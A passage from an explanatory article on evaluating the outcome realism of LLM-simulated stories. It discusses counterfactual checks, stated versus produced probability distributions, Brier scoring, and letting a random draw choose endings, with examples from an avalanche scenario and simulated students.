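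Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. The simulated beliefs generally shifted in the right direction, but the simulated actions showed no consistent pattern. Evaluators can run a similar check by changing a fact in the scenario. If the hut is an hour away instead of ten minutes, more companions should die after the skier leaves. If the death rate stays at 25%, the model probably isn't basing the ending on the facts of the story.

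### Asking the model for probabilities

Asking the model once, "Of 100 such companions, how many would die?" is quicker than running 71 playthroughs, but it measures the distribution the model states rather than how often companions die in its stories. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the distribution, it correctly gave 70% A and 30% B, even though it answered A in all 200 calls. On 100 opinion questions, the distributions it stated were less than half as far from real survey results as the distributions it produced by answering as one person at a time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found the same gap between stated and produced distributions with other random choices. It also found that the order of the options changed which ones the models preferred, so an evaluator shouldn't show the model the outcome scale before it writes a story.

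*Proper scoring rules* are the right tool for stated probabilities. Under such a rule, forecasters can expect their best score only if they state what they really believe. The best known is the *Brier score*, which for a single yes-or-no event is

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 75% of companions really die, a model that always says 75% averages 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.19. One that says 55% averages 0.23, and one that says 100% averages 0.25. The score requires real cases, such as the individual burials in the Swiss records. Where only the experts' figures exist, the evaluator can use the squared difference between the model's figure and theirs, which measures agreement with the experts and not accuracy.

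Evaluators shouldn't apply the Brier score to the endings of playthroughs, because a story in which the companion dies isn't a claim that death was certain. If they scored it as one, a realistic model would average 0.38 against real cases and a model that always had the companion die would average 0.25, so the less realistic model would get the better (lower) score.

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its stories can help a developer decide what to fix. Suppose the model in the invented avalanche example estimates that 75 of 100 companions die, but only 25 die in its stories. It can produce the right figure but doesn't use it in the stories, so better instructions might help. If its estimate is also 25, it is wrong about avalanches. Telling it to be realistic probably won't do much, so the developer needs to give it the survival figures. If its estimate is 75 and all the companions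 die in its stories, it is probably writing the most common ending every time.

These are only likely explanations, since the figure a model gives can change with the wording of the question. Whatever figure the model gives, softening has to be judged from the stories, because those are what players experience.

A developer can also avoid the problem by letting software choose the ending. The model states the probabilities, a random number generator picks a result, and the model writes a story that leads to it, much as a war-game umpire rolls dice on a table of results. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, used this method to simulate students answering questions about scientific research before and after reading about it. When the model answered the questions directly, it was far too accurate and never chose "I do not know". Having it state a probability for every option, including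 that one, brought the answers much closer to those of 30 real students.

The simulated students matched the real ones best after reading a paper's abstract and worst after reading only a tweet, when they said "I do not know" too often. Before reading anything, they still knew more than the real students. Soós and colleagues had tuned the simulation to the same study's results, so it might do worse with new students or new topics.
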